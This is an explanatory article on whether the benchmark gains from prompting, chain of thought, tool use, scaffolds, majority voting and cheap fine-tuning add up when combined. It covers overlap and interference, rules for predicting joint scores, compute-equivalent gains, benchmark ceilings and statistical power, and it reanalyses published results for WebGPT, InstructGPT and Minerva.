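# Do Gains from Prompting, Tools and Scaffolding Add Up? Combining Techniques That Improve AI Models After Training

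## The techniques and why their gains may overlap

A large language model acquires most of its abilities in one long and expensive training run. Developers and users can cheaply raise its scores afterwards by showing it solved examples, having it reason in steps, connecting it to a calculator or a search engine, running it inside a program that organises its work, or collecting many answers and picking one. These methods are called post-training enhancements, or techniques for short.

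Researchers usually report each technique's gain separately, measured on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with known answers. Suppose a model answers 40% of a benchmark correctly. One technique raises the score by 20 points, to 60%, and another raises it by 15 points, to 55%. If the gains add up, using both techniques would raise the score to 75%. But the score could also be 52%, 60% or 85%, and we can't tell which from the separate gains.

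Each added technique takes computing time, so users want to know whether a second one improves results once they have the first. Evaluators who test a model before its release want to know how much other people could improve it afterwards. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed a wide range of techniques and noted that researchers often combine them, but left open how large the total gain from such combinations is.

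### One problem, six techniques

A small word problem shows what each technique does. If Dan plants 3 rose bushes, each with 25 roses, and each rose has 8 thorns, there are 600 thorns in total. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave this problem to LaMDA, a Google model. LaMDA set up the right multiplication, 3 × 25 × 8, but got 300.

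Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples in the prompt before the question. For the rose problem, the prompt might open with eight other word problems, each followed by its answer in the same short form. These examples show the model what kind of task this is and what an answer should look like. They also make the prompt longer for every question, and Davidson and colleagues estimate the running cost at 5 to 50 times that of the question alone.

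With chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. For example, 3 bushes with 25 roses each make 75 roses, and 75 roses with 8 thorns each make 600 thorns. Wei and colleagues prompted this behaviour by adding worked steps to the solved examples, so the original version already combined chain of thought with few-shot prompting. Later users found that simply telling the model to think step by step often works. The extra text can make the model about ten times as expensive to run.

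Tool use lets the model call outside programs. Here the model would write the expression 3 * 25 * 8 and a calculator would return 600. In *PAL* (2022), short for program-aided language model, the model writes its whole solution as a program and a Python interpreter runs it. Other tools, such as search engines, supply facts.

A scaffold, also called a harness, is a program around the model that organises its prompts, tools, memory and repeated calls. On the rose problem, a scaffold might ask the model for a plan, ask again for code, run the code, and then show the model the question and the result and ask it to check the result. If the check fails, the scaffold goes back to the planning step. This is more than counting thorns requires, but it becomes useful on tasks with many stages.

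Developers can also sample many answers and choose among them. In majority voting, also known as self-consistency, the system submits the most common answer. If the model answers the rose problem five times and returns 600, 300, 600, 600 and 575, the system submits 600. Alternatively, a second model, called a verifier, grades the candidates, and the system submits the one with the highest grade. Davidson and colleagues describe a verifier that grades 100 candidates per question, at roughly 200 times the cost of a single answer.

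Cheap fine-tuning is the only one of the six techniques that changes the model itself. It is a short extra training run, for example on several thousand word problems with worked solutions, and typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. A model trained this way may write out its steps or call the calculator without being prompted. Fine-tuning can therefore substitute for several of the other techniques, which suggests why the gains might not add up.

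### Failures and remedies

Each technique raises a score by removing some particular way of losing points. The table sets out six of these.

| What goes wrong | Example | Techniques that remove it | A technique that leaves it in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread format | The model writes "six hundred" where the marking script looks for digits | Few-shot prompting; a scaffold that enforces the format; fine-tuning | Calculator |
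| Missing intermediate steps | The model multiplies 3 by 25 and stops at 75 | Chain of thought; fine-tuning on worked solutions | Majority voting, if most attempts skip the same step |
| Calculation slip | 3 × 25 × 8 = 300 | Calculator or code interpreter | A longer chain of thought |
| Missing fact | The question names a rose variety and the model does not know how many thorns it has | Search engine or document store | Majority voting |
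| Random error between attempts | 600 on most attempts, 575 on some | Majority voting; a verifier | One longer answer |
| No chance to see and repair a mistake | The first answer goes out unchecked | A scaffold that runs a test and calls the model again | Few-shot prompting |

*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer table of this kind, which pairs each symptom with a remedy that fits and one that probably won't help. The paper presents the table as a hypothesis, since one symptom can have several causes. In its worked example, which is close to the rose problem, a model sets up the right equations but makes the same arithmetic slip in several attempts. Voting then picks the wrong answer, but running the calculation as code helps if the model has translated the problem into the right program. On a set of word problems with large numbers,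 Codex, an OpenAI model for code, scored 23.1% with chain of thought and 61.2% when it wrote programs for an interpreter to run.

The gain from voting also depends on the task. Voting raised the score of PaLM 540B, a large Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, but only from 79.0% to 80.7% on a set of common-sense questions. This difference would make sense if the model's mistakes varied between attempts on the word problems but mostly repeated on the common-sense questions. Cai and colleagues warn that the scores alone do not establish this.

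How much a technique can help depends on how often the failure it fixes occurs. Wei and colleagues examined 50 wrong chain-of-thought answers from LaMDA. In 8% of them, the only fault was a calculation error. Another 16% had sound reasoning but used a wrong number, 22% lacked a single step, and the remaining 54% needed heavy rewriting, mostly because the model had misunderstood the question. A year later, GPT-4 made a different mix of errors on harder problems. Of 80 flawed solutions in *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023), 34 failed because the model did not retrieve the concept it needed, 30 because of algebra or arithmetic errors, and 15 because it turned the right concept into the wrong equation. Both models are long out of date, so these shares shouldn't be applied to current ones, but they show why the same technique can help one model a lot and another only a little.

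### Same failure, different failures, joint need

The model in the earlier example answers 40 of 100 questions correctly. The first technique corrects 20 of its 60 wrong answers, and the second corrects 15. If the first technique already corrects all 15 of those, using both raises the total only to 60. If the two techniques correct entirely different answers, the total is 75. It rises to 85 if ten of the remaining wrong answers each have two faults and each technique removes a different one, because those answers are corrected only when both techniques are used.

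Overlap means the joint gain is smaller than some stated rule predicts from the separate gains, and complementarity means it is larger. The rule in this example is plain addition, the simplest choice but not always the best.

Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, provide the clearest recent sign of overlap. They used ten multiple-choice datasets to test eight models that do not reason before answering, first with a direct question and then with five prompts that ask for reasoning. The prompts ranged from "think step by step" to an elaborate template in which the model invents and solves three practice problems first. All five raised scores by between 3.92 and 4.69 points over direct prompting, and the differences among them were negligible. A control prompt that only repeated the question produced no gain, so prompt length does not explain the improvement. Preet and colleagues conclude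 that all five prompts work the same way, by getting the model to write a derivation before it commits to an answer.

The paper did not test the five prompts in combination, so it offers only indirect evidence about whether their gains add up. Its second group of four models provides a closer test because these models already reason without being prompted to. None of the five prompts changed their score by more than 0.51 points. These models are different from the first group and stronger, so they had less room to improve, but they still got about 29% of the questions wrong under direct prompting. It is more likely that the prompts had little effect because the models were already working through the steps the prompts would have added.

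A technique's gain can also overlap with a fix to the scoring script. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether solved examples help models that are already instructed to reason step by step. On GSM8K the examples seemed to help, but the standard script took the last number in the output as the answer, while the instruction told the models to put the answer in a box. The script was marking correct answers as wrong, and the examples had helped by getting models to write answers in a form it could read. Once Cheng and colleagues corrected the script, the prompt without examples scored higher. The examples and the corrected script fixed the same failure, so the measured gain from each depended on which was added first. Some weak and older models, such as LLaMA2-7B, still gained from the examples after the correction, presumably because they could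 not produce the steps unaided. The same pair of techniques can therefore overlap on a strong model and add up on a weak one.

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) instead measured what chain of thought adds with and without solved examples in the prompt, and found about the same gain in both settings. The two results are compatible. If examples mostly show the format and chain of thought supplies the steps, neither reduces the other's gain much, even where one of them adds almost nothing.

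A good starting prompt can likewise provide most of the available gain. In *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025), testing combinations of prompt components and keeping the best raised F1 by 0.17 on average over an ineffective prompt. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Solved examples then added 0.03, and chain of thought lowered the score by a negligible amount.

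Different scaffolds can fix partly different errors. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had strong models write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, on questions about what people in a story believe and want. The eight strongest scaffolds each fixed 83% of the weak model's errors on average. They fixed many of the same easy errors but differed in which harder ones they fixed. Together, the top scaffolds fixed 97% of the errors. That is an upper limit for a system that ran all of them, because the scaffolds would give conflicting answers on many questions and the system would need a way to tell which one to trust.

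Some wrong answers can be corrected only by combining techniques, and the clearest example is chain of thought with a calculator. Of LaMDA's wrong answers, 8% contained only an arithmetic error, and another 34% contained an arithmetic error and some other fault. A calculator alone would not have corrected any of that 34%, and neither would fixing only the other fault.

The effect appears in the scores of UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters, on the word problems of the SVAMP benchmark. UL2 scored 10.1% with direct answers and 12.5% with chain of thought. When Wei and colleagues also ran the equations in its written steps through a calculator, the score rose to 28.3%. The calculator needs written equations, so it would have gained nothing without chain of thought, and adding the separate gains would have given a predicted score of 12.5%. On the same benchmark, PaLM 540B rose from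 69.4% to 79.0% with chain of thought but only to 79.8% when the calculator was added, because it seldom made arithmetic errors for the calculator to correct.

### Interference

Techniques sometimes interfere, meaning that adding one lowers the score that the others reach without it. In the opening example, a score of 52% for the pair would be interference, even though it is higher than the bare model's 40%.

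One reason gains may overlap is that techniques share limited space in the prompt. Wei and colleagues stopped at eight solved examples because the input could hold only 1,024 tokens (word fragments), so adding a retrieved document would have meant removing some examples. Current models accept far longer prompts, so this limit matters less now.

Techniques that add text to the prompt still compete for the model's attention, and the model may follow the added text even when it is wrong or irrelevant. One method in *ReasonLab* has the model write a background document and then answer from it. This lowered scores by 2.95 points on the four models that already reason, the only reliable loss among the techniques tested. Preet and colleagues suggest that this is because the method replaces the question's context, while the other prompts only add an instruction.

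Techniques also share a fixed limit on steps or output. Some models in *ReasonLab* had a combined limit of 4,096 tokens for reasoning and answer, so prompting a model to produce three practice problems first leaves less space for the real one. If a scaffold caps the number of calls, using more of them for checking leaves fewer for searching.

Mismatches between parts of a system can also hide gains. The practice-problem prompt makes the model print several answers in the same format, with the answer to the actual question last. A marking script that read the first answer would have cut that technique's score from 52.96% to 22.50%, while barely changing the others' scores. A developer who saw only the final score might well blame the prompt rather than the script.

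Interference becomes a bigger risk as the model gets better, because there are fewer errors to repair and more correct answers to spoil. In the experiments of Qian and colleagues, no scaffold builder's average fell below GPT-5.4-mini's score without a scaffold on any benchmark. With the stronger Gemini-3.5-flash, the average fell in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, mostly where the model had been doing well without help. On one benchmark with nested questions about who believes what, the average fell from 82% to 77%. Even the best scaffold for GPT-5.4-mini, which repaired 1,717 wrong answers out of 3,900 questions, spoiled 105 right ones. A benchmark score shows only the net result, so two techniques whose gains appear to overlap may be repairing different questions while one of them spoils answers the other got right.

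## How to calculate what two gains should add up to

The invented model from the opening example scores 40% alone, 60% with technique A and 55% with technique B. Suppose it scores 72% with both. Whether that counts as overlap depends on the score we expected, and there are at least three reasonable ways to calculate the expected score.

### Three predictions from the same scores

Adding the points, as before, predicts 75%.

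Another rule assumes that each technique removes a fixed share of the remaining errors. The model alone misses 60 of 100 questions. A removes a third of those errors, and B then removes a quarter of the rest. Together they leave 60 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 30 errors, a score of 70%.

A third approach uses odds, meaning the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. The model alone has odds of 40/60, or 0.67. A alone raises the odds to 60/40, a factor of 2.25, and B alone raises them to 55/45, a factor of 1.83. Multiplying 0.67 by both factors gives odds of 2.75, or a score of about 73%. Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the odds, because it turns multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The model starts at −0.41, A adds 0.81 and B adds 0.61, for a total of 1.01.

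| Rule | Predicted joint score | What an observed 72% would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Add points | 75% | Overlap |
| Remove shares of errors | 70% | Complementarity |
| Add log-odds | 73% | Slight overlap |

With gains of 2 points each, the three predictions would agree to within about a tenth of a point. When gains are large, the predictions differ more, and the choice of rule can reverse the conclusion. Uri Simonsohn made the similar point in 2017 on the statistics blog Data Colada that an interaction can be positive in log-odds and negative in the outcome itself.

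Studies of language models have used more than one rule for combining effects. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) adds them in points. The study combined requirements about output format, persona and urgency in coding prompts, and defined the interaction as the actual score minus the sum of the baseline and the separate effects. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) uses the same rule in a regression, where each scaffold component adds a fixed amount to the score whenever it is on. A second version adds a term for each pair of components. *IDEA* (2026) uses the equivalent formula in log-odds, but for factors in a decision rather than techniques.

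### Compute-equivalent gain

Twenty points on one benchmark may represent a bigger improvement than twenty points on another. To compare techniques across benchmarks, Davidson and colleagues convert each gain into training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to raise the score as much as the technique does. The calculation has four steps:

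1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute, with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach the higher score without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Step 3 is difficult because a model trained with exactly C′ rarely exists. Davidson and colleagues usually estimate C′ from whatever larger models other researchers have tested. In one case, a verifier trained on feedback about each reasoning step scored about 8 points higher on a math benchmark than a verifier trained only on final answers. A larger model, trained with roughly 200 times as much compute, had scored 20 points higher than a smaller one (72% versus 52%). If every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, an 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

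When a small model with the technique beats a larger model without it, the ratio of their training compute gives a lower bound on the gain, and no curve is needed.

The estimates get much less reliable when the curve extends beyond the data. On the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, one agent scaffold beat a simpler one by 39 points. The only available comparison between models was that GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5, with an estimated ten times the compute. The formula gives a compute multiplier of 10^(39/15), or about 400, but only if the same straight line continues far past the second data point. Davidson and colleagues call this estimate very uncertain.

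The measure can also become meaningless. On Aqua, a set of math questions, a model with 175 billion parameters scored lower than one with 52 billion when neither used chain of thought. The estimated gain from chain of thought was 0.05, as if using it were equivalent to losing 95% of the training compute, even though it raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points. And if no model can do a task without a tool, no amount of training compute can match the gain from the tool.

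### Why multiplying gains can mean adding points or log-odds

If technique A improves a model as much as 10 times the training compute would, and technique B as much as 5.6 times, the naive expectation is that using both would match 56 times the compute. Davidson and colleagues mention this expectation but suspect that the true figure is usually much lower. To test it against a benchmark score, we need to know how scores rise with compute.

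Suppose the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

score = a + b × log(C)

A technique with a compute-equivalent gain of g has the same effect as replacing C with g × C, so it adds b × log(g) to the score. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so multiplying two gains adds b × log(g_A) + b × log(g_B) to the score, which is the sum of the two separate improvements in points. In the invented example, if 10 times the compute adds 20 points, A is worth 10 times the compute and B is worth 10^(15/20), or 5.6 times. Together they are worth 56 times the compute, which adds 35 points and brings the score to 75%.

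A straight line can't continue forever, because two more techniques as strong as A would take the score to 115%. An S-curve between 0 and 100% avoids this. In its standard form, the log-odds of the score rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. The derivation is the same as before, except that multiplying the gains now means adding their increases in log-odds. If ten times the compute raises the model from 40% to 60%, A is again worth 10 times and B about 5.6 times, but their combined factor of 56 now raises the score only to 73%.

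The error-share rule also multiplies compute-equivalent gains, but it assumes a curve on which each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. So the three rules differ only in the curve they assume.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides reasonable evidence for the S-curve, which it fits to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It assumes that the log-odds of a score depend on the gap between a model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fit explained 81% of the variation on average. This supports the S-curve for describing how models differ, but it doesn't show that a calculator or a scaffold acts like extra compute. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*,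 Lifland, Becker and Campos often use the straight line to approximate a short stretch of an S-curve, which works for small gains but becomes less accurate as gains grow.

Converting a score into compute is much less certain than predicting the joint score. Ho and colleagues had only three families of Llama models from which to estimate how quickly capability rises with compute, and their estimates ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 units of capability per unit of log compute. On WinoGrande, the benchmark that sets their scale, A's improvement of 0.81 in log-odds would be equivalent to about 58 times the compute at the higher rate and about 860 times at the lower one. The rate cancels out when the product of the two compute multipliers is converted back into a score, so the prediction for the pair is 73% either way. To check only whether two techniques overlap on one benchmark, it is simpler to add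 the log-odds directly, without converting to compute.

Multiplying gains also assumes that a technique improves weak and strong models by the same factor. This assumption can fail, since chain of thought usually helps larger models more. For this reason, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which is about improvements to training methods, treats the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute rather than a single number. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly multiplies algorithmic efficiency by compute only on the condition that progress is scale-free, meaning that it works equally well at every scale. Ho and colleagues also assume this, because they lacked the data to test it in detail.

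The assumption matters because A makes the model stronger before B acts on it. Suppose B is equivalent to 5.6 times the compute on the original model but 8 times on a stronger one. The combined gain could then exceed the product of their separate gains even if A and B fix unrelated failures. An analyst would conclude that A and B complement each other, although B's gain might have grown in the same way on a larger model without A.

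### Which questions each technique fixes

None of these rules depends on which questions each technique fixes. In the opening example, the pair scored 60% when A already fixed every question that B fixed, and 75% when the two fixed different questions, assuming that neither turned a right answer into a wrong one.

If the two sets of questions overlap only by chance, A fixes a third of B's 15 questions, because it fixes a third of all the missed ones. B then adds 10 new correct answers, and the joint score is 70%. The error-share rule also predicts this score, since it in effect assumes that whether A fixes a missed question is independent of whether B fixes it.

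Real techniques probably fix more of the same questions than that, because some questions are easier to fix than others. Suppose 30 of the 60 missed questions are easier to fix and 30 are hard. A fixes 18 of the easier ones and 2 of the hard ones, while B fixes 14 and 1. Even if their successes are unrelated within each group, both will fix about 8 or 9 of the same questions, and the joint score will be between 66% and 67%. The scaffolds that Qian and colleagues tested showed this pattern, fixing many of the same easy errors. A joint score below 70% is therefore weak evidence that two techniques work in the same way.

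Overlap is easier to predict when one tool covers several kinds of error. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) lists arithmetic, unit conversion, simple counting, list manipulation and date arithmetic as areas where a Python interpreter removes mistakes in carrying out the calculation. A developer who has already added an interpreter should expect little further gain from a separate calculator or date tool, even if each produced a good gain when tested alone.

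If the joint score is above 75%, some questions must need both techniques, but such questions can exist at lower scores too. A joint score of 72% could mean that A and B fix 3 of the same questions and no question needs both, or that they fix 7 of the same questions and another 4 need both. A developer deciding whether to keep both techniques needs a record of which questions each version answered correctly to tell these cases apart.

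### Ceilings on the benchmark

A model that already scores well has few wrong answers left to fix. Another invented model scores 85% alone, 95% with A and 93% with B. Adding points predicts 103%, while the other two rules both predict about 98%. If the pair actually scores 97%, it falls 6 points short of the first prediction and less than 1 point short of the others. The 6-point gap reflects the 100% limit on scores, and some shortfall would appear however well the techniques worked together.

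The real ceiling is often below 100%, because some of the official answers are wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) used a statistical model from educational testing to flag suspicious questions in language-model benchmarks. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Land traced many of these errors to wrong labels that later benchmarks had copied from older datasets.

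As models improve, wrong labels account for a growing share of their remaining errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that on ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of difficult images, 42% to 48% of the errors of the five most accurate models were on images flagged as mislabelled. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) shows the same problem in a language task, identifying which meaning of a word a sentence uses. When corrections changed the labels of 211 items, GPT-5.5's answers went from wrong to right on 190 of them and from right to wrong on 5. Under the old labels, a technique that led a model to the right answers on these items would have appeared to make the model worse.

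Other questions may be out of reach because they need a tool or document that the system doesn't have. Whatever the reason, a ceiling changes the predicted score. Suppose 10 of the 100 questions in the original example are out of reach. The log-odds rule should then count only the wrong answers on the other 90 questions, which makes the ratio of right to wrong answers 40 to 50 for the model alone, 60 to 30 with A, and 55 to 35 with B. The prediction drops from 73% to just under 72%, so the observed 72% is no longer a sign of overlap.

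Guessing has the opposite effect. Ho and colleagues note that a model can score about 25% on four-option questions by choosing at random. An S-curve that runs from 25% to 100% predicts 77.5% for the same pair. The log-odds rule can give predictions almost 6 points apart, depending on the floor and ceiling. Analysts should state both limits, especially when they attribute a small shortfall to overlap.

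### Why interactions are hard to detect

Even with an agreed rule, a benchmark may have too few questions to show whether two gains follow it. Under the rule of adding points, the interaction is the joint score minus the two separate scores, plus the baseline, which gives 72 − 60 − 55 + 40 = −3 points. Each of these four scores contains some chance error.

The standard error is the typical size of that chance error. For a score near 50% on 100 independent questions, it is 5 points. If each version answers its own set of 100 questions, the difference between two versions has a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. An interaction involves four scores, so its standard error is 10 points. The usual 95% interval extends about 20 points in each direction, so the observed −3 is compatible with anything from severe interference to strong complementarity.

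Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 3 points would take about 4,300 questions per version. A study of that size would still miss a true 3-point interaction about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 8,700 questions per version.

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gives a rule of thumb for planning such studies. A technique's average effect, measured both with and without the other technique, uses all four scores and has a standard error of 5 points in this example. The interaction's standard error is twice as large. If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, detecting it equally well requires a standard error a quarter as large, which takes 16 times as many questions. The 3-point interaction in this example is much less than half of either technique's gain, so detecting it would take even more questions.

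Asking every version the same questions usually reduces the standard error, because a question that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formula for the standard error of a difference between two scores. If the correlation between the two versions' results is 0.5, the standard error in the example falls from 7 points to 5. If all four versions correlate equally at 0.5, the standard error of the interaction falls from 10 to 7. Positive correlations between the joint version and the baseline, and between A alone and B alone, increase the interaction's standard error, so it falls only if the other four correlations outweigh these two.

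Asking each question several times also helps, because a model can give different answers on different attempts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical comparison between two models has a standard error of about 6 points when the models answer separate questions and 4 points when they answer the same ones. The error falls to 1 or 2 points when researchers also average over repeated answers.

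Miller advises against making the model deterministic as a shortcut, because lowering the randomness setting may shift the score or make results vary more between questions. For example, a question that the model gets right 60% of the time can become one that it always gets right. The standard error also has to account for questions that come in groups. On DROP, where several questions refer to the same passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if every question were independent.

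Researchers can also miscalculate how many questions they need. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a common mistake, which is to apply the correction for shared questions to the noise of one score instead of the noise of the difference between two scores. In its example, the correct number is about 1,028 questions, but the mistake gives half that.

These difficulties affect the studies that do report interactions. Jadhav and colleagues tested 164 programming problems, and their largest shortfall from the sum of the separate effects was 12.2 points. Their formula combines three separate effects, so it counts the baseline's chance error twice. The standard error could have been as high as 11 points if each prompt had been tested on different problems. They used the same problems throughout, which probably makes it considerably smaller. But the significance test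 they describe compares one prompt with another and doesn't test the interaction.

Liu had a related problem when fitting a regression to 32 combinations of five scaffold components, with 100 questions per combination. The model without interactions explained 92% of the variation in scores. Adding a term for each of the ten pairs raised this to 94%, but lowered the share explained in combinations left out of the fit from 87% to 75%. Liu concludes that the effects are mainly additive. A more cautious reading is that the data were too noisy to estimate ten interactions. Tool use accounted for most of the differences between combinations, so a model could fit well overall and still miss interactions among the other components. The scores were also unstable. Tool use alone scored 0.284 in the first run and averaged 0.233 over ten runs.

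*Legal RAG Bench* (2026) observes that most evaluators of legal AI don't test for or report interactions. The paper's analysis of search components and language models gives each question its own baseline, so differences in question difficulty don't obscure the comparison.

Failing to find an interaction does not show that it is small. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) makes this distinction for ingredients used during training. It measures gains in nats, a unit of prediction error, and treats 0.02 nats as the smallest interaction that matters in practice. The largest average interaction between two ingredients was 0.012 nats, or about 0.017 with a margin for noise, so the study could conclude that interactions between pairs were small by its own standard. Its figures are half what the definition above would give, so 0.012 nats means that one ingredient changes the other's benefit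 by about 0.024 nats.

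## Estimates drawn from published benchmark results

In December 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated the gains from these techniques using scores that other researchers had published from 2020 to 2023, rather than running experiments. They converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, using one paper per technique. Their five categories are tools, prompting, scaffolding, solution choice (sampling several answers and picking one) and data (fine-tuning on more or better examples). Most of the gains were above 5x, and many were above 20x.

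| Category | Technique | Estimated gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use five tools | 1 on translation; more than 20 on math and factual questions | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Few-shot prompting | About 2 on two benchmarks; more than 26 on SuperGLUE | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | About 9 on some tasks; 1.2 to 2 on most tasks with newer models | None | 10 times |
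| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | More than 10 on programming problems | None | 80 times |
| Solution choice | Verifier grading 100 answers | More than 26 on math word problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Orca, a small model fine-tuned on larger models' explanations | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |

The models in the table are long out of date, but the spread within each row is still informative. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters and a few solved examples in its prompt beat the 175-billion-parameter version without examples, which had taken 26 times as much compute to train. On a test of everyday physics and another of questions about conversations, the same small model beat a model twice its size but none larger. Toolformer translated no better after it was given access to a translation system.

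Chain of thought looked much stronger on PaLM than on newer models. On GSM8K, it helped the 62-billion-parameter PaLM more than scaling the model up to 540 billion parameters did, which gives a gain of about 9. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with a newer family of models, they found gains between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. The measure did not work on the eighth, Aqua. Most of the newer tests involved less math. PaLM's largest version had also been trained on too little data for its size, so the extra parameters improved it less than they should have, which made any technique look good by comparison.

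### Combinations in WebGPT and InstructGPT

The highest figures in the review belong to systems that combine techniques: 220 for WebGPT, 3,900 for InstructGPT and over a million for Minerva on one benchmark. Davidson and colleagues doubt the individual estimates, with good reason, and put little confidence in the conclusion that combining techniques helps enormously.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 demonstrations of people using a web browser to answer questions. It also trained a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and used it to pick the best of several answers, a method known as best-of-n. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, browsing plus best-of-4 improved the smallest model more than growing GPT-3 to 175 billion parameters did, even though that growth took 220 times the compute.

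But larger versions of GPT-3 did not give truthful and informative answers more often, so almost any improvement would have exceeded the gain from scale. The separate estimate for browsing, about 13, does not help split up the 220, because it comes from different questions and measures the gain from an eightfold increase in demonstrations.

The WebGPT experiments include a much better test of combining techniques, which the review doesn't use. Nakano and colleagues also trained the browsing model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well. People preferred this model's answers to the original browsing model's 58% of the time, and preferred best-of-64 answers to the original's 68% of the time. If the two gains were independent, the combination should win about 58% of comparisons against best-of-64 alone, but adding reinforcement learning offered little or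 no benefit.

The gains from reinforcement learning and best-of-64 clearly overlap here. Nakano and colleagues suggest that this is because both methods optimize for the same reward model's score, and because reinforcement learning makes the model's answers less varied, which leaves best-of-64 with fewer real alternatives to choose from.

Davidson and colleagues got the figure of 3,900 for InstructGPT by multiplying their estimates for two successive training steps, 30 and 130. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, first fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations and then applied reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on human rankings. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the demonstrations improved people's ratings more than a 30-fold increase in model size would, and that reinforcement learning then improved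 them more than a 130-fold increase would.

The factor of 130 describes what reinforcement learning added to an already fine-tuned model, so multiplying it by the factor of 30 from demonstrations is a reasonable way to estimate the total gain. This calculation assumes that demonstrations give a 30-fold gain at every model size. It can't show whether separate gains multiply, because there is no estimate of reinforcement learning without the demonstrations. A gain of 3,900 would make the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT equivalent to a plain GPT-3 with about 5 trillion parameters, 29 times the size of the largest one that existed. The direct comparison supports the more modest claim that people preferred the small InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which is about 130 times as large.

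People's preferences were also what the training aimed to improve. The gain was zero on many other language benchmarks, and scores on a few, including DROP and a French-to-English translation test, fell until Ouyang and colleagues mixed some of the original training text back in. Prompting alone gave part of the benefit. People preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few solved examples.

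### Majority voting in Minerva

The most detailed figures are for Minerva. To build it, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, fine-tuned PaLM on scientific papers and web pages, which they cleaned in a way that preserved the formulas. They then took a majority vote over up to 256 answers per question. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from fine-tuning alone and from fine-tuning with voting, so dividing the second estimate by the first gives the factor by which voting multiplies the gain.

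| Benchmark | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain from fine-tuning and voting | Factor added by voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 1,700 | 1,200,000 | About 700 |
| OCWCourses (university science problems) | 67 | 2,400 | 36 |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice science and math) | 5 | 12 | 2.4 |

Voting raised the 8-billion-parameter Minerva's score by 11 points on MATH (from 14.1% to 25.4%) and by 12 points on GSM8K (from 16.2% to 28.4%). With gains this similar, it would be strange if voting were equivalent to multiplying compute by 700 on one benchmark and by 1.2 on the other.

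The difference comes from how much scale helped PaLM before any fine-tuning. Going from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, roughly 67 times the compute, added 7.3 points on MATH and 52.4 on GSM8K. If accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, voting's 11.3-point gain on MATH matches the gain from about 670 times the compute (67^(11.3/7.3)). Its 12.2-point gain on GSM8K matches the gain from about 2.7 times the compute (67^(12.2/52.4)). This calculation closely reproduces the table's factors for MATH, OCWCourses and MMLU-STEM. The published factor of 1.2 for GSM8K looks too low, perhaps because the two estimates behind it come from models of different sizes.

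The MATH estimate also extends a line far beyond its data. PaLM's best score on MATH was 8.8%, and even the small Minerva without voting scored higher than any size of PaLM. Davidson and colleagues call some of these gains implausibly high and suspect that the straight line does not describe how scores rise with compute.

If we fit an S-curve instead of a straight line to the same smallest and largest PaLM models, voting is equivalent to using about 5 times the compute on MATH, 4 on OCWCourses, 2.4 on GSM8K and 2.3 on MMLU-STEM. The combined gain on MATH falls from 1,200,000 to about 1,200. A curve through two points is still a crude estimate, and it ignores guessing on the multiple-choice questions. But it removes almost all of the disagreement between benchmarks, so the straight line probably caused most of that disagreement.

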